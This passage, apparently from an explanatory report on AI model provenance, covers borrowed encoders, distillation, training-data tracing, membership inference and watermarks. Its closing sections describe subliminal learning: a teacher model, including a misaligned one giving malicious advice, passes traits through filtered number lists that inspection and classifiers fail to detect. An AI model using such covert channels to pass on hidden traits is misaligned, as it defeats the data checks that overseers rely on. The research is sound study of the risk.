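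Some losses can be identified exactly, though. *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026), from the South Korean internet company Naver, describes a model whose audio encoder produces ten vectors per second of sound. The model averages every five successive vectors into one, so a minute of audio takes about 120 tokens instead of 600. The average doesn't depend on the order of the five vectors. If one number in them runs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, its average is 0.2, as it would be if the 1 had come first. The language model can recover the order only if the encoder has recorded it elsewhere in the vectors.

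### Which distinctions survive

The simplest limit a borrowed encoder carries with it is its image resolution. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares two versions of one Google encoder, both attached to a Qwen2.5 language model. One version takes images of 256 by 256 pixels and divides them into 256 patches, while the other takes images of 384 by 384 pixels and divides them into 576. The larger input raised the score on document questions from 15.92 to 24.62 and on reading text in images from 39.51 to 50.33. The score on a general question-answering test barely changed (68.08 to 68.07), and one captioning score fell from 85.89 to 77.92. A buyer who tested only general questions would miss the improvement in reading text, which matters for scanned letters.

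The weights impose a less obvious limit. Most borrowed image encoders come from a kind of training that OpenAI popularised in 2021 with CLIP. The developer takes a batch of images and their captions, and trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that each image's vector uᵢ lies close to the vector vᵢ of its own caption and far from the others. For each image, the training reduces

−log [exp(s(uᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(uᵢ, vⱼ)/τ)],

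where s is cosine similarity and τ controls how heavily near misses count. (Google's SigLIP scores each image-caption pair separately, but it also learns from whether they match.) If a caption says "a street sign in Seoul", the encoder has to distinguish street signs from dogs, but it gains little by recording which street the sign names. The captions thus largely determine which differences between images leave a clear mark on the vectors, and anyone who copies the encoder copies the result.

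Developers have some ways round this. In Qwen3-VL, the language model's first three layers receive vectors from three different levels of the encoder, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), so a detail that the encoder's later layers discard may still get through from an earlier one. Similarly, OpenAI trained Whisper to transcribe speech, but *Whisper-AuT* (2026) cites earlier work which found that the encoder's intermediate layers still hold information about other sounds. A developer can also retrain the encoder. The argument about identical vectors applies only while the encoder stays fixed, and only to the layers whose output the language model receives.

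### How a language model trains an encoder

Naver built an image encoder, HyperCLOVA X CLIP, without copying weights, and described the stages. It set the roughly 637 million weights at random, then trained the encoder on images paired with Korean and English text, as in CLIP, for about 30 billion samples (probably including repeats). Naver found that this taught the encoder to match an image with the overall meaning of a sentence, but not to read small text or describe every detail.

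In the second stage, Naver connected the encoder to a temporary language model, smaller than the one in the final product, and trained the combination to respond to images. It then removed the temporary language model and kept the encoder.

During such training, the language model predicts the next word of an answer, and the program measures the error, L. To find out how to change the encoder's weights θ, it works backwards. If z is the encoder's output and h is the projector's, then

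∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂h)(∂h/∂z)(∂z/∂θ).

The first factor describes how the error would change if the language model received slightly different vectors, and it depends on the language model's own weights.

In a toy version, each part has a single weight. The encoder multiplies an input of 1 by 0.5, the projector leaves the result unchanged, and the language model multiplies it by 2, which gives 1. The right answer is 2. With a squared error of ½(1 − 2)² and a step size of 0.1, the program raises the encoder's weight from 0.5 to 0.7. If the language model's weight had been −2, its output would have been −1, and the program would have lowered the encoder's weight from 0.5 to −0.1. The two cases differ only in the language model's weight, and that difference reverses the direction of the encoder's update.

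*UniWhisper* (2026) connects Whisper's encoder to Alibaba's small language model Qwen3-0.6B through an adapter, then freezes the language model and trains the encoder and adapter. Every update to the encoder therefore depends on the language model's weights, even though none of them are copied into the encoder.

The language model still influences the encoder this way, but less than in ordinary distillation, because the right answers come from the training data and the language model mostly affects how the encoder presents what is in the image. Naver calls the removed model a "temporary teacher" and doesn't identify it. The influence stayed inside the company if the teacher was one of Naver's own models. If it was somebody else's, Naver's statement that it imported no weights into the encoder would still be true, and a weight comparison would find no trace of the teacher.

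### Where Qwen's encoders came from

Alibaba changed the source of its Qwen models' encoder from one version to the next. The first Qwen-VL used image-encoder weights from OpenCLIP, an open-source reproduction of CLIP, according to *Training a Vision Language Model as Smartphone Assistant* (2024). For Qwen2-VL, Wang and colleagues started from Apple's DFN encoder. They replaced the part that records each image patch's position, so that the encoder could take images of any size, and trained it further.

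Alibaba redesigned the image encoder for Qwen2.5-VL and trained it from scratch, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), so the encoder no longer inherited weights from Apple. But Qwen3-VL uses a borrowed encoder again. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* says that it starts from the official checkpoints of SigLIP 2, Google's successor to SigLIP. The two smallest models use a version with 300 million weights, and the others use one with about 400 million. A buyer who had established that Qwen2.5-VL's encoder was Alibaba's own would therefore have been wrong to assume the same of Qwen3-VL.

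Alibaba also used Qwen2.5-VL to prepare training data for its successor, Qwen3-VL. It fine-tuned one version of Qwen2.5-VL to rewrite image captions, and used Qwen2.5-VL to refine the labels on 30 million images of text without human annotation. Qwen3-VL's encoder therefore has weights that came from Google and then changed during training on text from an Alibaba model.

Alibaba first borrowed its audio encoders and later trained its own. *Qwen-Audio* (2023) started from OpenAI's Whisper-large-v2, and its successor started from Whisper-large-v3, according to the *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (2024). OpenAI trained the original Whisper models on 680,000 hours of speech. The model card for large-v3 lists about 5 million hours, 4 million of which OpenAI transcribed with large-v2. For Qwen3-Omni, Alibaba trained a new audio encoder from scratch on 20 million hours. But the *Qwen3-Omni Technical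 Report* (2025) says that 80% of that data was Chinese and English speech with pseudo-labels, which are transcripts written by a model.

For the next version, Alibaba named the model that produced the labels. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes an audio encoder trained from scratch on 40 million hours of audio, with text generated by the speech-recognition model Qwen3-ASR. Alibaba built Qwen3-ASR on Qwen3-Omni, according to the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026), so the new encoder was trained on transcripts from a model that inherited Qwen3-Omni's weights. "From scratch" accurately describes the encoder's own weights, but if Qwen3-ASR regularly mistranscribes a surname, the encoder will have trained on that mistake as though it were correct.

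The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) says that the layers of the latest speech model's audio encoder start from the weights of Qwen3, a language model trained on text, where their shapes allow it. Alibaba changed the attention in the non-streaming version so that each moment of sound could draw on later moments as well as earlier ones. It then trained the encoder on unlabelled speech, and after that with a temporary decoder that learned to write transcripts. Alibaba discarded this decoder, much as Naver discarded its language model. An auditor who compared the encoder only with other speech encoders would miss its origin in a text model.

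One product can also contain several borrowed parts. Mini-Omni2, a small model that handles images and speech, combines OpenAI's CLIP and Whisper encoders with Alibaba's Qwen2-0.5B, according to *Mini-Omni2* (2024). Products from different countries can share a part. *ChildVox* (2026) notes that the audio encoders in NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio both start from Whisper-large-v3, so a flaw in it could have reached both. *Qianfan-VL* (2025) reports that Baidu's image encoder started from InternViT, which came from a laboratory in Shanghai. "Chinese" would fairly describe that encoder's known history, but it would describe Mini-Omni2 poorly, because Mini-Omni2 combines Chinese weights with OpenAI's.

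### Frozen, retrained and imitated encoders

A developer who borrows an encoder can leave its weights frozen. The copy then has exactly the strengths and blind spots of the original. It is also easy to identify, because its weight matrices match the original's number for number. (A hash of the whole model file won't match, since the file also contains the projector and language model.)

*VideoLLaMA 3* (2025) compared frozen CLIP, DFN and SigLIP encoders within the same multimodal model. SigLIP did best, especially on tasks that involve reading text. Each encoder received images at its own usual size, from 336 to 384 pixels across, so the weights may not account for the whole difference.

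The projector also affects how much of an encoder's knowledge reaches the language model. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced OpenAI's CLIP with a larger DFN encoder and tested how well the models could tell similar categories apart. The change raised scores by 4.5 percentage points when the projector had a separate round of training first, and by 2.8 points when it didn't. Without that round, general question answering got 2.5 points worse. A poor result may therefore mean that the projector fails to pass on a distinction the encoder makes.

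Most large developers train the copied encoder further. For Qwen3-VL, Alibaba first trained only the projector, on 67 billion tokens, and then trained the whole model on about 2.1 trillion more. Such training can teach the encoder to distinguish things that the original could not, but its origin can usually still be identified from its weights.

Reports don't always make clear where an encoder's weights came from. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) says that Naver's earlier model "adopts the Vision Transformer (ViT) architecture from Qwen2.5-VL" and that Naver kept training the encoder on Korean landmarks, cultural subjects and script. An architecture is only a design, and the passage doesn't give the source of the weights. Digital Watch's *AI sovereignty test in South Korea reaches a critical phase* reports that developers had found Naver's encoder to be nearly identical to Alibaba's, during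 the dispute that led to Naver being disqualified from the government's project. Sionic AI's measurements of Naver's encoder point to copied weights, and copied weights would still match after a lot of further training on Korean material.

A third option is to train new weights to imitate other encoders. NVIDIA's RADIO family is the best-known example. NVIDIA shows the same image to a new encoder and to several existing ones, such as a CLIP-type encoder and Meta's DINOv2 and Segment Anything, and trains the new encoder to reproduce all their outputs. In simplified form, it minimises

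Σₖ λₖ ‖Hₖ(E_new(x)) − Eₖ(x)‖²,

where Eₖ is the k-th teacher, λₖ is its importance and Hₖ is a small network that converts the new encoder's vectors into that teacher's format. The student can learn which images a teacher treats as alike, including any the teacher wrongly confuses, without receiving a single weight from it.

The image encoder in *Penguin-VL* (2026) starts with weights from the text model Qwen3-0.6B and then learns to match the features of an existing image encoder, its teacher. Starting from a language model's weights gave an average score of 34.6, compared with 31.3 for random weights. A weight comparison could probably link this encoder to Qwen3-0.6B if an auditor thought to try a text model. It wouldn't link the encoder to its teacher, just as Thakur and Khoury's score didn't link distilled language models to their teachers.

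To find imitation, an auditor would have to compare how the two encoders represent the same images, using a measure such as CKA. A positive finding would count as descent under Cisco's definition, which includes distillation. But the auditor would first need to know how similar two encoders become when neither has learned from the other.

### Do independent encoders converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks get better, their representations converge on a shared model of the world, even if they learn from different data or different kinds of data. The main test lists each item's ten nearest neighbours according to each network, then measures how much the lists overlap. The researchers found that, for captioned pictures, better language models produced lists that overlapped more with those from image encoders.

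The agreement was still low in absolute terms. The highest score between a language model and an image encoder was about 0.16, so their two lists of ten neighbours shared fewer than two items on average. Chance alone would give about 0.1 shared items in a set of roughly a thousand, so the models clearly have some structure in common. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 counts as strong or weak alignment.

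*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that wider and deeper networks tend to get higher scores on some similarity measures for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. When the researchers corrected for this, the convergence in measures of overall structure largely disappeared, but the agreement about near neighbours remained.

If independently trained encoders converge even to a limited degree, a high similarity score isn't enough to show that one descends from another. If Naver's encoder and SigLIP both place photographs of terriers close together, that shows only that both have learned about dogs. As with language models, an auditor would need a baseline of independent encoders trained on similar data, and can't choose them without knowing what the suspect encoder was trained on.

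### Naver's Korean tests

Two encoders also can't converge on something that only one has learned about. Naver tested its encoder against others on four sets of Korean tasks: naming what an image shows, recognising brands and places common in Korea, reading Korean text in images, and matching images with Korean descriptions. It reports that SigLIP and DFN scored close to zero, and attributes this to their mainly English training data. Naver's encoder did much better in Korean and about as well as they did in English.

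This is Naver's evaluation of its own product, reported in a post that promotes the model for defence work. Still, an encoder trained with few Korean captions would plausibly handle Korean script badly. If no caption depends on the difference between two Korean words, training does little to make the encoder represent that difference.

But the scores probably overstate the weakness that a multimodal model would inherit. This type of encoder doesn't produce words, so testers usually compare the image's vector with the vectors that its partner, the text encoder, produces for possible answers. If the text encoder can't process Korean, the score for matching images of dogs to the Korean word for "dog" will be near zero even if the image encoder represents dogs well. Multimodal models normally keep only the image encoder. A better test would be to attach each image encoder to the same Korean-speaking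 language model, train the projectors on the same data, and ask questions about the same images. Of the four tasks, reading Korean text is the most likely to reveal a weakness in the image encoder itself.

Further training seems able to repair much of the damage. Qwen2-VL's encoder began as DFN, one of the two that scored near zero in Naver's tests, yet Wang and colleagues list Korean among the languages the model can read in images. By then, Alibaba had trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, including a lot of text in images. Like Naver's claim, this one comes from the model's maker. If both are right, a frozen DFN encoder handles Korean poorly, but a model that starts from one can still learn to read it. Naver's result may not apply to Qwen3-VL, because Naver's post names SigLIP, whereas Alibaba used SigLIP 2, which Google trained on more languages.

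Naver's other evidence for its encoders is mixed. The new model, HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B, beat the company's earlier model, which is twice its size, on every benchmark in the comparison, with a gain of 11.3 points in reading infographics. But Naver had also added long worked examples of reasoning and a round of reinforcement learning to the training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the encoder contributed. The largest gain, 51.7 points, was on a test of mathematics with images, where that added training probably mattered most.

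The test result Naver cites is weak evidence that SEED 4B's audio encoder helps. Naver trained the encoder on only about 1,000 hours of speech, and says the model's score of 42.2 on a test of speech in videos confirms the encoder's contribution. But Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B, which has no audio encoder, scored 46.1 on the same test. Either it received the speech in some other form, such as subtitles, or many of the questions can be answered from the pictures. Testing SEED 4B with its audio switched off would have been a much better comparison.

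### An encoder trained from scratch

Naver pretrained its encoder on 30 billion samples before connecting it to a language model. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer needs that separate stage. The researchers, from Meta and New York University, trained every part of their models themselves, using the same data and the same total computing for each method. This total included the encoder's pretraining, which most earlier comparisons had not counted.

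The main test used a language model with 1.7 billion weights and an image encoder with 0.4 billion. It compared encoders pretrained in four ways, including a CLIP-type method, with one that started with random weights and learned alongside the language model. When pretraining took up 7.4% or 15% of the computing budget, all four pretrained encoders performed about as well as the one trained from scratch. When it took up 60%, the models did clearly worse, because too little of the budget remained for training the parts together.

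Pretraining gave no clear advantage even when the researchers did not count it towards the total amount of training. More pretraining raised the encoder's accuracy at recognising objects from 80.4% to 84.4%, but the complete model answered questions about images best after the shortest pretraining, and a model with an encoder trained from scratch did equally well. When the researchers started with a finished language model, the pretrained encoder did worse than the one trained from scratch, mostly on charts and text. Brown and colleagues suggest that the encoder trained from scratch could adapt to the language model from its first update, whereas the pretrained one had to unlearn features that omitted fine detail.

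A model may still need weights reserved for images. The researchers also fed image patches almost directly into the language model, and tried putting the encoder's 0.4 billion weights elsewhere.

| Where the extra 0.4 billion weights went | Average score on image questions | Score on text and charts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate encoder, trained from scratch | 44.4 | 38.2 |
| Nowhere (no encoder) | 39.0 | 25.2 |
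| A wider language model, shared with text | 38.6 | 29.3 |
| First eight layers, for images only | 45.0 | 36.0 |
| Last eight layers, for images only | 35.1 | 23.3 |

Weights that processed the image early helped, but the same number placed later did not. Here the patches reached the language model without first passing through an encoder, so the late layers didn't fail because an encoder had left out information. This suggests that early processing also matters for another reason, perhaps that the language model can use fine detail only if something organises it first.

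These results weaken the idea that a copied encoder gives a model abilities its developer couldn't otherwise obtain, but the study has limits. Brown and colleagues pretrained their encoders on the same images they used for the complete models, and they say a released encoder trained on additional data might still help. SigLIP 2, for example, was trained on 40 billion image-text samples. The study's images came with English text, so it can't show how well a new encoder would learn Korean. The largest language model in the study had 6.4 billion weights, far fewer than the largest commercial models.

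The size of the training run probably matters too. In *Penguin-VL*, an encoder that started from random weights scored 3.3 points lower than one that started from copied weights. *Whisper-AuT* presents fine-tuning Whisper as a way to improve an audio encoder at a fraction of the cost of Alibaba's training on 20 million hours of audio. Borrowed weights help most when a developer can't afford to train for long. Some well-funded developers have stopped borrowing. Moonshot AI, for instance, trained the image encoder in its Kimi K3 from scratch together with the language model.

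Even the new encoder in Brown's experiments learned from another company's model, because every version trained in the multimodal stage on captions that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B had generated. Using the same captions for every method keeps the comparison fair, but the experiments leave open how well a new encoder would do with text that no model had written. If Qwen2.5-VL often misses some kind of detail, its captions will omit it, and an encoder trained on them may learn to ignore it too, even though it shares none of Alibaba's weights.

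## Can training data be traced from one model to the next?

The captions that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL wrote for Brown's encoders didn't transfer any of its weights, so anyone looking for their influence has to investigate the training data. Normally, only the developer can provide a complete list of the documents it used. Statistical tests can sometimes show that a developer used a large collection, but they are much worse at detecting single documents. Investigators still depend mostly on what the developer discloses to learn whether another model wrote some of the data.

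### Matching outputs to training text

Dataset documentation usually describes whole collections rather than individual documents. A developer may list Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, without listing the pages kept after filtering. Even basic facts get lost as people copy and repackage datasets. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre et al., 2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them.

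A few developers publish their training data as well as their weights. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, does this for its OLMo models, so anyone can search the training text for phrases the models write. *OLMoTrace* (Jiacheng Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches 4.6 trillion tokens in a few seconds. The tool uses an index that sorts every position in the text by the words that follow it, so a program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the range it has to search. For 4.6 trillion positions, this takes about 42 halvings. OLMoTrace finds long stretches of a reply that appear word for word in the training data, keeps those with the rarest words, and displays the documents that contain them.

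A match shows that the text was in the training data, but not that it caused the reply. If a model writes that water boils at 100 degrees, thousands of documents contain the phrase, and deleting any one of them would probably change nothing. The tool also misses documents that the model paraphrases. To measure cause, a developer would have to retrain the model without a document and compare the results. Influence functions estimate the outcome without retraining. For a document z and a reply q, the estimate is roughly

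∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where each gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a text pulls the weights, and H describes how sharply the error curves around the trained model. H has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers can only approximate it for a large model.

Open training data can also show which other models' outputs a model was trained on. The published data for the reasoning version of Ai2's later model, Olmo 3, shows that Ai2 trained it on pairs of answers, with the better answer from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and the worse one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

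### Was this document in the training data?

Most developers keep their training data private, so an author who suspects that a model learned from her book can only test the model. Membership inference tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether its developer trained it on a given text. The simplest test uses the fact that training lowers a model's error on the texts it processes. The tester calculates the average error per token,

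L(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

and guesses that x was in the training data if the error is unusually low. But every model has a low error on a nursery rhyme, so better tests subtract the error of a reference model or concentrate on the hardest words. Shi and colleagues took the second approach in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2024), on the reasoning that an unseen text usually contains a few words the model finds very unlikely.

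They tested the method on Wikipedia articles, using old articles as training data and articles about events from 2023 onwards as unseen text. It ranked a training article above an unseen one about 72% of the time. But articles about 2023 differ from older ones in ways unrelated to training. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr separated training text from unseen text in several such benchmarks better than the published tests had. They did this without using a model, sometimes just by looking for dates.

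Duan and colleagues removed this shortcut in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) by taking seen and unseen texts from the same collections. Most tests on Pythia models then did barely better than random guessing. Developers train large models on most of their text only about once, so a single document leaves very little trace. Unseen documents also share many phrases with seen ones, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

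Hayes and colleagues (2025) got somewhat better results by training many reference models, some with a given text and some without it. In realistic conditions, though, their test ranked a text from the training data above one outside it less than 70% of the time, and few outsiders could afford to train the reference models.

A publisher with thousands of articles can combine many weak signals. Suppose training on a text shifts its membership score by a tenth of a standard deviation. A test on single texts would rank a seen text above an unseen one only 53% of the time. But if the publisher compares the average scores of n seen and n unseen texts, the test statistic is about 0.1 × √(n/2), which is 2.2 for n = 1,000 and 5 for n = 5,000. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a combination of many membership scores, using half the texts to find which scores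 are informative and the other half to compare averages. The method identified training data from the Pile with p-values below 0.1 and no false positives.

Dataset inference needs unseen texts of exactly the same kind as the suspect ones. If a newspaper compares its published articles with unpublished drafts, the test may detect the effects of editing rather than training. An author can avoid this problem by generating 1,000 random strings in advance, picking one at random and hiding it in her web pages. Later she ranks all 1,000 by the suspect model's error, from lowest to highest. If the developer never used her pages, the published string is equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of coming first is 1 in 1,000.

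Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend designs like this in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), because the false-positive rate of ordinary membership tests can't be reliably estimated. They also accept long, word-for-word reproduction as evidence. However, a single hidden string on one website may leave too little trace to measure.

Traces of a document can also pass from a teacher model to a student distilled from it. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023), Jagielski and colleagues ran membership tests on students and identified some examples that only the teacher had trained on. Their models were small, so the result doesn't establish that an author could find her book in a student of a commercial model.

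### Inkling and Kimi K2.5

Membership tests are of little use for text that another model generated for one private training run, because the investigator has no copy to test. Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup, disclosed in July 2026 that it had used such text to train its model Inkling. Its announcement, *Inkling* (2026), describes "a model we trained from scratch". The company pretrained the 975-billion-weight model on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, but the next stage of training used synthetic data from open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

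The two statements are compatible, because "from scratch" describes the weights. Inkling also largely follows DeepSeek-V3's design for dividing work among experts, which again involves no copied weights. By contrast, the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 itself, according to Semafor, so Composer 2 inherited Moonshot's weights. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that Moonshot made that model by training its earlier Kimi K2 on roughly 15 trillion more tokens. A full provenance record for either American model would therefore go back at least to Kimi K2.

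Thinking Machines says the stage with synthetic data took a small fraction of the computing, most of which went into reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and a program rewards good results. (Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) puts the Kimi data in the "final training phase", which is right only if the phrase covers everything after pretraining.) The amount of computing is a poor measure of influence because reinforcement learning strengthens answers that a model already produces some of the time, and a short earlier stage can determine what those answers are. But Inkling's written reasoning became terser over more than 30 million practice attempts, so at least some of its style changed after the synthetic-data stage. Comparing saved copies from before and after that stage would show much more about the data's influence.

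The company's formal documents are less informative than its announcement. Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), which EU law requires, lists "N/A" for model dependencies and identifies the models that generated synthetic data only as "internal models and third party models". The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) doesn't name a teacher model either. AIAL's *Inkling* (2026), an assessment by a research group in Dublin, gave the EU summary a C+ and marked its section on synthetic data as needing major improvements in clarity. A buyer who read only the company's formal documents would have no reason to investigate Kimi K2.5.

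### What a student learns from generated text

To distil a model through text, a developer sends prompts x to the teacher, collects its replies y, and trains the student to reduce

−Σ log p_student(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

This error, averaged over many replies, is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the teacher starts 30% of its replies to some kind of question with "Certainly", the student will tend towards the same share. A developer who wants only the teacher's skill at mathematics may therefore also get some of its phrasing, typical reply length and mistakes, even though the student copies none of the teacher's weights.

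The teacher's owner can exploit this by making the proportions slightly unnatural. In one common kind of watermark, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a random "green" share of the vocabulary, such as a quarter, and the teacher chooses green tokens a little more often than it otherwise would. A student trained on the text can pick up the same bias. If G of T tokens are green and γ is the expected share, the test is

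z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

If 25% of tokens would be green by chance (γ = 0.25), a student that produces 27% green tokens gives z = 4.6 over 10,000 tokens, which would occur by chance about twice in a million tests. Over 1,000 tokens, z is only 1.5. The owner also has to discount repeated phrases, which make the sample look larger than it is. Sander and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that such a trace can survive training. When the student's weights were public, they obtained p-values below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked.

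As with planted fingerprints, only the owner can prepare this test. Pan and colleagues (2025) found that paraphrasing the teacher's text before training on it could stop the student from inheriting the watermark. A watermark that works by changing how a provider samples tokens does not protect a model like Kimi K2.5, because anyone can download the weights and sample from them without it.

Without a watermark, investigators can compare writing styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues trained a classifier that identified, with 97.1% accuracy, which of five well-known chatbots had written a text. It is harder to identify the "teacher" model whose outputs were used to train a "student" model. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa and colleagues found that shared phrases were unreliable evidence, but that students tended to copy their teachers' preferred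 sequences of parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by two nouns. Such tests choose from a list of candidate teachers, so they may pick the closest match even when the real teacher isn't on the list. Two students of the same teacher can also write so similarly that one is mistaken for the other's teacher.

A model's claim to be ChatGPT is the most popular evidence online that it learned from OpenAI's model, but it is probably the weakest. The model's training data may instead have included ChatGPT conversations that people posted on the web. Similar internal representations aren't reliable evidence of a shared teacher either. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) predicted in advance that models with a shared distillation history would represent true and false statements most similarly. The prediction failed, and two models trained without a teacher scored higher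 on similarity than both distilled families. This is a side result in a single-author study of small models, but it supports the earlier caution about inferring imitation from representations.

### Accusations between American and Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of large-scale distillation. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and said it had linked the accounts to the companies partly through internet addresses and request data. This could be strong evidence of who sent the requests, but Anthropic holds the records, so outsiders can't easily check it. Collecting replies also doesn't establish which of them were used to train a released model. A critical Chinese account from Fudan University cites a Bloomberg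 report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about such attempts through an industry safety forum. The account notes that this was not part of the forum's publicly stated agenda.

Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* relies on public evidence instead. He argues that Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 document a deliberate effort to distil the reasoning of leading models, including "adversarial" distillation, which is done without the model owner's consent. Others can check these papers, unlike private logs. But a paper by one laboratory can't establish how another trained its commercial model.

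In July, China's commerce ministry made the reverse accusation, that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models during development (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). The ministry named no company in that statement, but there is some support for it because Thinking Machines had disclosed twelve days earlier that it used Kimi K2.5 for Inkling. Hsiao (2026) also describes borrowing in both directions in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

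However, Anthropic and the Chinese ministry are complaining about different conduct. Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5's weights for others to use, while Anthropic sells access to Claude on terms that forbid using its replies to build a competing model. Finding that both sides distil doesn't settle whether either broke an agreement. Inkling may have learned indirectly from Claude if Anthropic is right about Moonshot and the collected replies went into Kimi K2.5, but nobody has publicly established that whole chain.

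### Subliminal learning

A teacher's style and mistakes are visible in its text, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a teacher can also pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. They told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and thought about them all the time, then gave it short lists of numbers to continue. A filter accepted only correctly formatted lists of up to ten whole numbers between 0 and 999. From 30,000 replies, they kept 10,000 that passed and used them to fine-tune a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano.

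They then asked the student for its favourite animal with 50 differently worded prompts. Its answer was the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Students trained on numbers from an ordinary copy showed no such change.

Another version of the experiment used a teacher that had started giving malicious advice after training on insecure code. This time the filter also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, compared with none for the original model and less than 1% for the controls. Neither human inspection nor language-model classifiers reliably found the trait in the data. Putting the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training on them didn't transfer the trait.

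The effect mostly disappeared when the student started from a different model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other, but the researchers learned that OpenAI had started both from the same weights. The researchers also found this pattern in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained a student to copy a few meaningless extra outputs of its teacher on images of random noise. A student with the same starting weights as its teacher could then recognise more than half of real digits, although it had never trained on images of digits or their labels.

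Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose both models start with weights θ₀, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. On any input, the teacher's output changes by approximately JΔ_T, where J records how much each weight affects each output. The student has the same starting weights and therefore the same J. If it takes one step towards the teacher's output, with squared error and step size η, its weights change by

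Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T.

Multiplying the two changes position by position and adding up the results gives

Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore can't move against the teacher's direction, whatever the inputs were. If the teacher's step reduced its error on text about loving owls, the student's step will also reduce that error or leave it unchanged.

For example, suppose a number-writing output depends on two weights, with J = (1, 2), and the owl training changed the teacher's weights by (0.1, 0). The teacher's output changes by 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, training the student to match that output changes its weights by (0.01, 0.02). The student's first weight moves in the same direction as the teacher's, even though the student was trained only on the number output. Its second weight also moves, while the teacher's stayed fixed, so the student gets a distorted version of the teacher's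 change.

If the student starts from different weights, its J is different, and its output already differs from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to owls. The theorem then no longer guarantees transfer, but transfer is still possible, which is consistent with the weaker effects Tang and colleagues found between different starting weights. The theorem also covers only one very small step, so it doesn't predict the size of the effect after thousands of steps on sampled text.

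### Replications and limits

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) independently repeated the animal experiment on three open models, using the same procedure and training adapters with five random seeds. The effect was largest in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, smaller in Google's Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral-8B. The paper also tested preferences for politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher model that preferred Donald Trump, Qwen students named him in about 78% of replies, compared with 0.06% for the controls.

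Some results complicate the main finding. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals. Qwen's share of valid answers in the animal tests also fell from about 99% to 50%, so the training damaged its ability to answer the question. Replacing numbers with chess moves weakened the effect, but restricting the numbers to a single digit strengthened it, contrary to the team's expectations. A simple classifier could barely distinguish numbers from a teacher that favored pandas from ordinary ones, ranking a pair correctly 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

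Transfer also depends on training settings. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that transfer rises and then falls as adapters get larger. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 (a measure of an adapter's size), and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect largely disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that students trained only on numbers also became more likely to produce images matching the teacher's trait, and that this depended less on adapter size. Most still did so at rank 256, and students trained without adapters still produced more cats than the original model did.

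Ordinary training tasks can also carry traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in all eight new tasks it tested, though on summaries a preference for whales almost always transferred and a preference for giraffes never did. It also presents a way to detect and prevent the transfer without harming the student's work. An auditor still has to decide which traits to test, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) suggests testing a wide range. Across 30 traits, teachers often passed on related traits in consistent groups, even where transfer of the same trait varied a lot.

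### Did a finance model inherit DeepSeek's censorship?

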